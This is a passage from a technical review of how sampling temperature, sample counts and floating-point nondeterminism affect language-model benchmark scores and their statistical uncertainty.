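Qwen3-4B's score hardly changes over the whole temperature range, while Llama-3.1-8B loses almost all of its score. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since Hermes-3-8B scored 42.7% at T = 1 in this run and 36.0% in another run at the same settings. Of all thirteen models, six lost between 17 and 38 points from T = 0.7 to T = 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six include Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, so recent models can also have large losses. Models built on the same base model can differ too. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Hermes lost 19 points and Llama lost 38.

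*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports scores for six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures between 0 and 1. Scores for two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The other models scored lower as the temperature rose when they answered without reasoning first.

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, asked ten commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find faults in engineering requirements and compared the results with experts' judgments. They report that temperature changed the error rates only modestly and in no consistent direction. The error rates were high, and even the best Anthropic model typically found only 47% of the problems that the experts had identified. Its misses therefore mostly reflect the limits of its ability, and a better temperature would not have fixed them.

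Google's Gemini 3 models were similarly steady in the *3DCodeBench* tests, even though the task is to write code. Gemini 3 Pro and Flash scored about the same at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. Pro's scores changed little up to 1.5, but at 2.0, the highest setting the service accepts, they fell by roughly 10 points when it worked from text and 18 when it worked from images. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7 and got worse above 1.0.

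Small tests can also show a trend when temperature has no real effect. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 31.4% at T = 0, 32.1% at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at T = 1, each based on 156 answers, and concludes that a moderate temperature is best. However, a moderate temperature produced only one more correct answer than greedy decoding, 50 instead of 49. Chance alone would typically move a score based on 156 independent answers by almost four percentage points, so the results are compatible with temperature having no effect.

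### How a random token does damage

La Rosa's fragile models lost accuracy at T = 1.3 mostly because more of their responses gave no usable answer. He sorted the MMLU-Pro responses into correct answers, wrong answers, and responses that hit the length limit or contained no answer that the scoring program could find. In the six fragile models, the share without a usable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, while the share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell. One response from Llama-3.1-8B starts with a sensible plan for an accounting problem but ends in a string of unrelated words and word fragments that continues to the length limit.

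A coherent response can also hit the limit, so La Rosa had another language model label a sample of responses without telling it the temperature. It labelled all eight of Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off responses from T = 1.3 as nonsense by the end, and all eight from T = 0.7 as coherent but unfinished working. The 19 responses that Llama did finish at T = 1.3 had an accuracy of 78.9%, the same as greedy decoding on those questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that Llama could still solve these problems when its text stayed coherent.

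Longer responses are more likely to contain a fatal token, as in Aboulalaâ's 500-token example. If each token has a chance h of starting a breakdown, a response of n tokens avoids one with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. In La Rosa's data, 51% of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K responses hit the length limit at T = 1.3. The median GSM8K response, over all the models at T = 0.7, was 212 tokens long, and a 51% failure rate over 212 tokens corresponds to an h of about 0.34%. On MMLU-Pro the median was 398 tokens. With the same h, 74% of those responses should break down, and 86% actually hit the limit. Length thus accounts for much of the difference between the two benchmarks. The rest may come from harder questions, on which the model is less sure of each next token and more likely to sample a bad one.

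*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) varies the number of steps within one kind of task. It tests whether nested expressions are preserved when converted to a model's text and back. The paper reports results for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy fell from 35.7% to 13.9%, with most of the loss above T = 0.4. Accuracy on expressions nested five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, but accuracy on those nested two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature. The paper infers that moderate temperatures would be unlikely to change its ranking of models. Results from one model cannot support this, because a ranking changes when some models lose more accuracy than others.

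The effect of temperature depends on the required format of the answer as well as its length. Many different texts can lead to the same multiple-choice letter, so an odd word that would break a program often doesn't change a multiple-choice answer. This fits Song's results, where MixEval and MMLU-Redux scores moved by about a point on average and HumanEval scores by almost 16. When Song and his colleagues raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's temperature to 1.5, it struggled to solve GSM8K and HumanEval problems at all but still did fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares two conversational replies and can overlook an awkward phrase.

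La Rosa also tested the role of unlikely tokens by removing them. He used top-p, top-k, min-p, which drops any token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the likeliest token's, and top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. At T = 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 7.0% with plain sampling to 16.0% with top-p, 39.5% with min-p and 48.8% with top-nσ, which is slightly above its score at T = 0.7. Since the temperature was 1.3 in every case, the loss of accuracy must have come almost entirely from the least likely tokens.

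For the models that kept their accuracy, none of these filters made a clear difference at T = 0.7 or T = 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points. But for Llama-3.1-8B, min-p already added 11 points on MMLU-Pro at T = 1. Song's team sampled from the full vocabulary at that temperature, so some of the losses they measured would probably have been smaller with a filter. A company that deploys a model with a filter may see a smaller drop than the one in their table.

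Every model's capability score falls at a high enough temperature. La Rosa tested three models on GSM8K at temperatures up to T = 2.0. Gemma-3-12B scored 3 points lower at T = 1.3 than at T = 0.7, 15 points lower at 1.5, 43 at 1.7 and 84 at 2.0. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68 points lower at 1.5 than at 0.7. Testing only at 0.7 and 1.0 would have missed most of the difference between these two models.

### Why an average can stay flat

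A benchmark score can stay the same across temperatures even when success rates on individual questions change. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the probability of success on each question changes with temperature. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming, mathematics and a multiple-choice test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 responses at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from 0.075 to 4.2, far more samples than an ordinary evaluation uses.

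Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding answers the question correctly, the probability of a correct answer starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If greedy decoding gets it wrong, the probability starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. Many questions with the second pattern peak just above temperature zero. These tend to be easy questions where the most likely text contains a mistake that a little randomness is enough to avoid.

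A flat average, like the one Renze and Guven found, therefore does not mean the model answers each question equally well at every temperature. Losses on the questions that greedy decoding gets right may have cancelled out gains on the others. The average would also stay flat if the model were so sure of its answers that temperature changed hardly any of them. We cannot tell from the average alone which explanation is right.

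Orly and his co-workers were mainly interested in pass@K, so their paper concentrates on the success curves and on many attempts rather than on pass@1. They define a question's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − p)

with p taken at the question's best temperature. This is the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success. A question with p = 0.1 has a hardness of about 9.5, and one with p = 0.01 a hardness of about 99.5. Harder questions have a narrower range of temperatures that work well, although the range shrinks only with the logarithm of hardness.

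The best temperature also differs from question to question, so spreading the attempts over several temperatures might help. Orly and colleagues calculated that the best possible spread beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each number of attempts. Their explanation is that, with K attempts, the outcome depends mainly on questions whose hardness is close to K, because the model will solve much easier questions at almost any reasonable temperature and will fail much harder ones regardless. This supports choosing the temperature to suit the number of attempts, as Chen and colleagues did for Codex.

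### Why reasoning models often do better with sampling

Reasoning models tend to score higher with sampling at moderate temperatures, even though the formula for random damage would predict the heaviest losses for them because they write the longest responses. In the engineering tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b improved as the temperature rose with its longer reasoning setting, while other models without reasoning got worse. The researchers therefore used temperature zero for models that answered directly and each model's default, usually around 1, for models that reasoned.

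A likely reason is that greedy decoding cannot escape a loop. Suppose a model has started to repeat a paragraph, and at each step the token that continues the repetition has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1, while one other token, which would break the loop, has a probability of 0.01. Greedy decoding always picks the likelier token, so the loop never ends. At T = 0.6 the other token has a probability of only about 0.05% per step, but the chance of drawing it at least once in 1,000 tokens is about 38%. At T = 1 escape is practically certain. Random draws, which can introduce errors into a short program, are therefore useful in a long chain of thought. They may also do less harm there, because a model that checks its working has a chance to correct a bad draw.

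*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for this reason. DeepSeek, for example, switched from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 to evaluate R1.

*A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* measures the repetition in a small reasoning model, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model was run with greedy decoding and with 32 sampled runs at T = 0.6. The paper reports loops as a share of the wrong answers. The table converts this into a share of all questions, because the number of wrong answers also changed.

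| Test | Score, greedy | Score, sampled | Lost to loops, greedy | Lost to loops, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 80.3% | 7% | 4% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5% | 63.6% | 15% | 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 40% | 20% |

Sampling reduced looping on all three mathematics tests and halved it on AIME 2024, the hardest, but scores rose much less. On AIME, 20% of the questions no longer ended in a loop, yet accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, less than one of the competition's 30 problems. Most of the responses that no longer looped must have reached a wrong answer instead. Models seem to loop mainly on problems they would have failed anyway, so the number of loops overstates how much greedy decoding lowers scores. The paper's own modified model gained about as much from sampling, between 1.9 and 2.4 points.

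The effect can be larger when a model is close to failing for other reasons. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models whose weights have been compressed to two bits each to save memory. For the compressed Qwen3-32B, moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The share of responses that looped fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the average response shrank from 10,248 tokens to 7,325. A higher temperature can help a model leave a loop only if the model can produce a better continuation. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed in the same way, stayed at 16 to 17% accuracy with either method, and almost all of its responses looped or reached the length limit.

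These gains of one to four points are much smaller than the 16 points that Jiang, Bao and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. The difference makes it more likely that their result is partly due to the higher length limit on their sampled responses.

Too high a temperature can still lower reasoning models' accuracy. In a check with only 25 questions per benchmark, La Rosa switched on Qwen3-8B's long chain of thought and compared T = 0.7 with T = 1.3. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same, at 94% and 96%. On MMLU-Pro it fell from 56% to 46%, a loss of 10 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Without the long chain, the same model had lost only about 3 points.

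## How many samples a score needs

La Rosa's interval for Qwen3-8B's loss, 2 to 20 points, is too wide to show whether the effect is slight or serious. The test used 25 questions, and another 25 of the same kind would have given a different score. The model's answers were also sampled at random, so a second run on the same questions would probably have given a different score too. Drawing more answers per question reduces the uncertainty from the random answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

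### The variance of a score

The variance of a score is the average squared distance between the score and its long-run mean if the test were repeated many times. The standard error is the square root of the variance. About 95% of the scores would fall within two standard errors of the mean.

On a question with success probability p, a single answer earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the variance of that mark is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it is zero when the model always or never succeeds. Averaging K independent answers divides it by K. The questions also differ in difficulty, so p has a variance of its own, Var(p). By the law of total variance the two parts add up, and averaging over n independently chosen questions divides the sum by n:

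variance of the score = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p)) / K] / n

Here E means the average over questions. Miller set out this decomposition for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Adding questions shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding samples shrinks only the second. If the evaluator cares only about the n questions in the benchmark, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions, so Var(p) drops out and the variance is E(p(1 − p)) / (nK).

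Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions, as AIME 2024 does, and suppose the values of p are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then Var(p) is 1/12 and E(p(1 − p)) is 1/6. The table gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Samples per question (K) | Questions drawn from a wider population | The same 30 questions every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
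| No limit | 5.3 | 0 |

With 64 samples per question, a score of 50% on these 30 questions has a margin of error of about two points either way. As an estimate for competition problems in general, the same score has a margin of more than ten points, and taking more samples won't bring it much below that.

The relevant column depends on the purpose of the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts treating the questions as fixed when they are themselves the goal, as in a driving theory test with a published question list or an important open problem in mathematics. Most people who read an AIME score want to know how good the model is at mathematics, so they need the middle column. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, estimate the two quantities separately and call them benchmark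 accuracy and generalized accuracy.

For a fixed set of questions, the formula gives the number of samples directly. A standard error of s requires

K = E(p(1 − p)) / (n s²)

In the example, reaching a standard error of one point takes 56 samples per question. A benchmark of 500 questions with the same spread of difficulty would need four, which is a good reason for DeepSeek to draw 64 responses per question on AIME and fewer on several other benchmarks. When the score is meant to generalize to a wider population of questions, Miller's rule is to stop adding samples once E(p(1 − p)) / K is much smaller than Var(p). In the example, this happens when K is much larger than 2.

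### Variation between real runs

Published reruns agree fairly well with these figures. Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek's choice of 64 responses and found that runs of the same model could differ by more than 3 points with 16 or fewer responses. The standard error for 16 samples is 1.9 points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.6 points. About one pair of runs in four would therefore differ by more than 3 points.

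With 64 samples the corresponding figure is 1.3 points. Wen and colleagues used 64 samples to replicate the published AIME 2024 scores of four models, and their results differed from the originals by 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.5 points.

In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) present a way to train a model on its own majority answers. To check their measurements, they scored fixed models three times with different seeds, drawing 32 answers per question at T = 0.6. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024 and 0.2 to 0.8 on AMC 2023, an easier competition with 83 questions in their version. If the values of p are evenly spread, the formula gives standard deviations of 1.3 points for AIME 2024 and 0.8 for AMC 2023.

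The observed values are mostly lower because real success probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. In one AMC run, the untrained model failed every sample on 10 of the 83 questions, and on another 48 it was right in 98.6% of samples on average. Questions like these add almost nothing to E(p(1 − p)). Putting the success rates from that run into the formula gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. The measured values are consistent with this, since three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

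Reruns with new seeds use the same questions each time, so they don't measure the uncertainty in the middle column. Gkountouras and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculates the result. On AIME 2024, their method raised the model's score by 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 19.8.

Whether a result counts as real can depend on whether its uncertainty is measured across seeds or across questions. A rival method that trained on the correct answers scored 3.1 points higher on AMC than the paper's own method. This gap is several times the variation between seeds, so new runs on the same 83 questions would probably show it again. But the bootstrap interval runs from −0.3 to 6.9 points, so the advantage might not exist on other questions of the same kind.

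### Why greedy decoding does not make a score more precise

Miller, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness of the answers. In principle, every p would then be 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) would be zero for every question and one run per question would be enough.

His objection rests on a property of scores that can only be 0 or 1. If m is the mean score, then Var(p) equals E(p²) − m², and E(p(1 − p)) equals m − E(p²). For one answer to one randomly chosen question, the two parts add up to

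m − m² = m(1 − m)

The E(p²) terms cancel, so the total variance depends only on m, not on how the variance divides between questions and answers. Greedy decoding removes the variance of the answers, but the variance of the questions increases by the same amount unless m changes.

In the 30-question example, m is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. A greedy run that also scores 50% has the same standard error as a single sampled run, 9.1 points. Repeating the greedy run cannot reduce this error, but sampling 64 answers per question reduces it to 5.4 points. A greedy evaluation would need about 87 questions to be as precise.

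Miller gives two examples with true-or-false questions that a model answers in one token. In the first, the probability p of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions at T = 1. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so p becomes 1 for the half of the questions where it was above one half, and 0 for the other half. The mean of p stays at one half, but Var(p) triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

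In the second example, p is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Greedy decoding then raises the mean from 2/3 to 3/4, and Var(p) increases fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance for a single answer does fall slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16, but only because the score is now an estimate of a different and higher number. (With longer answers, the greedy answer can be wrong even when p is above one half, but the cancellation still holds.)

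Wang's measurements support the argument. He compared models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding and executing code, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The total noise in the differences between models was similar at both temperatures, but most of it came from variation between sampled answers at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2.

Variance from the choice of questions doesn't matter to an evaluator who only needs results on a fixed set. Greedy decoding then removes the remaining noise, apart from small differences caused by hardware and software. If a product uses greedy decoding, one greedy run is nearly enough to show whether an update broke any of its 500 test prompts.

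If an evaluator wants to know how often a model's sampled answers are right on a set of questions, greedy decoding replaces a random error with a constant one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's greedy HumanEval score, for example, would exceed its sampled average by the same amount on every repetition, while the errors of sampled runs would average out.

Greedy decoding can still give a closer estimate than sampling when samples are few and its constant error is small. On the 30 questions in the example, a single sampled run typically misses the true average by 7.5 points, so a greedy score that was off by three points would usually be closer. But an evaluator can't tell from a greedy run how large its error is. Measuring that error takes enough samples to estimate the average without the greedy score.

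Small changes to a model can also have large effects on a greedy score. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a little more training can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the score on that question may jump from 0 to 1 while p barely changes. This probably contributed to the variation between checkpoints that DeepSeek gave as a reason for abandoning greedy decoding.

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can remove answer noise by reading the probability of the correct letter directly from the model's output, as Miller recommends. This gives p exactly, as an unlimited number of samples would, without changing the temperature. It doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because p then depends on all the chains of thought the model might write.

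### Repeated answers are not new questions

Sampling 64 answers to each of 30 questions gives 1,920 results. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. This is nearly five times too small for a claim about new questions, because the results still come from only 30 questions, but slightly too large for a claim about the same 30, because it includes differences in difficulty between questions that would not change if the test were repeated.

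Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, mostly at T = 0.3. With the more detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the problems on average. Pooling its 495 marks gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide if the score is meant to apply to new problems, and 4.1 points wide if it applies only to these 99. The other models' pooled intervals were also roughly half the correct width for new problems and, in most cases, about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

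Extra runs would have added little precision on this benchmark. Averaged over the models, 79.7% of problems passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little answer noise to average away. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, compared with a limit of 42% in the example with evenly spread values of p. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than in many evaluations, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

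A budget can go towards new questions or towards more answers to the existing ones. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of samples when a new question costs c_q and one answer costs c_a:

K = √[ (E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p)) × (c_q / c_a) ]

If a new question costs as much as 50 answers, the formula gives 10 samples per question for evenly spread values of p and about 4 for the LeetCode data. If new questions cost nothing, one answer per question is best. The formula needs estimates of both parts of the variance, which a single run cannot separate, so the paper recommends a pilot with two or three runs. Evaluators using AIME 2024 can't choose between more questions and more samples, because the competition has a fixed set of problems.

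Questions can also overlap with one another. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The evaluator takes each question's score minus the overall mean, adds up these deviations within each cluster of related questions, and only then squares them:

(standard error)² = (1/n²) × Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's deviations)²

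If the deviations in a cluster tend to have the same sign, they add up, and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the two standard errors are close. Miller calculated both for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Related questions | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Share a passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
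| RACE-H | Share a passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | One problem in many languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

When all clusters contain m questions, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. The same formula applies to repeated answers, where each question is a cluster and K replaces m. In the 30-question example ρ is 1/3, so with 64 answers per question the correction multiplies the pooled variance by 22 and the standard error by 4.7.

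Even a small correlation between tasks in the same cluster can substantially increase a score's variance when clusters are large. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), all of SWE-bench's tasks come from 12 repositories. If 500 tasks were divided evenly among them and ρ were only 0.05, the variance would be about three times what it would be if the tasks were independent.

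Generating more versions of the same questions can also do little to make a score more precise. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses 100 templates for school-level word problems and fills each with 20 different sets of details. A model's score in one language is based on these 2,000 problems, but its standard error is 2.29 points. If the problems were independent, the standard error would be at most about 1.1 points. Increasing the number of versions per template from 10 to 20 reduced the standard error by only 3%. Halving it would take about 400 templates.

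### Comparing two models

Most readers use benchmark scores to compare models, and a difference between two scores has a standard error of its own. If the models answer different questions, the variances of their scores add up. If they answer the same questions, part of the uncertainty cancels:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance between two models' scores is positive when the same questions tend to be hard for both. An easy set of questions then raises both scores and affects the difference between them less. A paired comparison uses this covariance: the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and calculates the standard error of those differences.

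Suppose two models each have values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1 on 30 questions, and the correlation between the two models' values is 0.5. The standard error of the difference, in points, is as follows.

| Comparison | One sample per question | 64 samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 12.9 | 7.6 |
| Paired | 11.8 | 5.4 |

With one sample, pairing helps only a little, because most of the noise comes from the models' random draws, which are unrelated and so don't cancel. Pairing helps more once averaging over samples has removed most of that noise. Even then, the scores would have to differ by almost 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

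Miller uses the same assumptions to calculate how many questions a benchmark needs, but he makes an arithmetic error. He puts the variance of the paired difference, before any answer noise, at 1/9, but his inputs give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time therefore takes about 727 questions, not the 969 he reports. Both figures assume that p is known exactly for every question. With one sampled answer per question from each model, the same test would need about 3,600 questions, and with ten, about 1,000.

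Wang measured these effects on real results. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison can detect differences down to about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Two training runs that started from the same model differed by a borderline 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging the scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

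He also found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, the answers usually contribute more noise to a paired comparison than the questions do. In the LeetCode study, the questions contributed far more noise than the answers, but Zhou and colleagues calculated those figures for single models at a lower temperature. Pairing removes much of the question noise that dominates a single model's score, so extra samples are more useful for comparing two similar models than for estimating the score of either one.

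Leaderboards rarely report any of this. In the LeetCode study, 12 of the 15 gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant, even with paired comparisons and five runs per problem. The top three models could not be reliably ranked.

A benchmark with thousands of questions separates models better, though not perfectly. In *evalci*, a paper on a software library for such statistical tests, Chandrahas (2026) re-analysed the scores that Meta's Llama 3 report gave for nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Even if all nine models were equally good, testing all 36 pairs at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Chandrahas therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant.

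| Higher-scoring model | Next model down | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |

All three are borderline, with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Without the correction, a standard test gives each gap a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03, which would normally count as significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so he could not pair the models' answers. A paired test would probably be more sensitive, so he treats three as an upper limit.

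The paper's introduction misapplies Miller's finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. It cites this as evidence about repeated samples, but the figure comes from DROP, where the clusters are questions about the same passage.

Chandrahas notes that readers can't tell from the Llama 3 table whether all nine scores came from the same evaluation set-up. If one developer used greedy decoding and another sampled, that difference alone could cause a gap of about a point, and no standard error would reflect it.

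## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice

Two developers who use greedy decoding can still get different scores from the same model on the same questions, because the logits can differ slightly from one run to the next. Sometimes the difference is enough to change which token has the highest logit.

### From rounding to a different answer

Computers round the results of most calculations to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and token A's logit is the sum of eight numbers: 10.0 followed by seven copies of 0.04. The exact sum is 10.28. Adding from left to right, the computer gets 10.04 at the first step and rounds it to 10.0. This repeats at every step, so the result is 10.0. If the computer instead splits the list into two groups of four, the first group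 comes to 10.0 and the second to 0.16, and their sum of 10.16 rounds to 10.2.

Suppose token B's logit is 10.1 in both calculations. Greedy decoding picks B after the first calculation and A after the second. The model then continues from different text in each case, so all the later tokens can differ too.

Rounding in real models can be about this coarse. Many run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows the probabilities at a point where two greedy answers to the same question split. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In logits, "know" led by 0.125 in the first run and was practically tied with "have" in the second, so a change of one rounding step was enough to remove a lead of nearly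 six percentage points.

### The Thinking Machines Lab experiment

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, explains why the order of addition changes. The calculations that produce a model's next token don't depend on which core of the GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, finishes first, contrary to a common theory that blamed the cores' unpredictable finishing order. The post points out that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

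How each sum is split up depends on the size of the batch, which is the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may switch to a routine that splits each sum among several cores, like the two groups of four in the example. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can't see or control.

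To measure the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have split later.

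Horace He fixed this by rewriting three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 responses were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 with a deterministic version that had a better attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

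Companies that sell access to models don't generally promise identical answers at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, quotes Anthropic's documentation as warning that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic". The paper attributes this to batching "rather than" floating-point rounding, but these are two parts of one cause. A change in batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, and this order affects the sum because of rounding.

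### How far greedy scores move

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that temperature zero reduced the variation in ChatGPT's programs without removing it. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama-3 models and Mixtral-8x7B ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best and worst scores from the ten runs were 5 to 15 points apart.

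The paper also reports a much larger gap for Mixtral, which answered 75% of the college mathematics questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 3% in all ten. The discussion section misdescribes this gap as a difference between runs. The figures are Mixtral's pass@10 and pass^10, which would be equal if greedy decoding were repeatable. Atil and his co-workers used hosted models and couldn't inspect the servers, so rounding may not explain all of the variation. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic.

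Yuan and colleagues controlled the hardware themselves and ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the set-ups, in percentage points, for BF16 and for FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
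|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The 9.2 points equal almost three of AIME's 30 problems. A single sampled run had a standard error of 7.5 points in the earlier 30-question example, so greedy decoding probably made this model's score no more stable than sampling one answer per question would have. Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because their chains of thought are long and their two most likely next tokens are often nearly tied.

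Switching to FP32 removed almost all the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. Yuan's team proposes an alternative, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was nearly as stable.

They also claim that BF16 adds noise to sampled scores, but their evidence is weak. On AIME, the two reasoning models' BF16 scores had standard deviations across set-ups of 1.7 and 1.5 points with 16 samples per question, and 0.4 and 0.9 points with 64. In the 30-question example, random draws alone would produce standard deviations of about 1.9 points with 16 samples and 0.9 with 64. With 64 samples, the first model's score also varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

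### Three meanings of "reproducible"

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 score was fairly stable in BF16, yet more than 90% of its responses differed in wording between set-ups. Whether that result counts as reproducible depends on what has to stay the same. Joshi and colleagues, who argue against making identical output the goal, distinguish three standards, which for a benchmark come to the following:

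- **Identical text.** Every repetition produces the same response, character for character.
- **The same label.** The wording may change, but the judge gives each response the same mark.
- **The same distribution of answers.** Individual responses and marks may change, but each question keeps its success probability p, so repeated scores differ only by chance.

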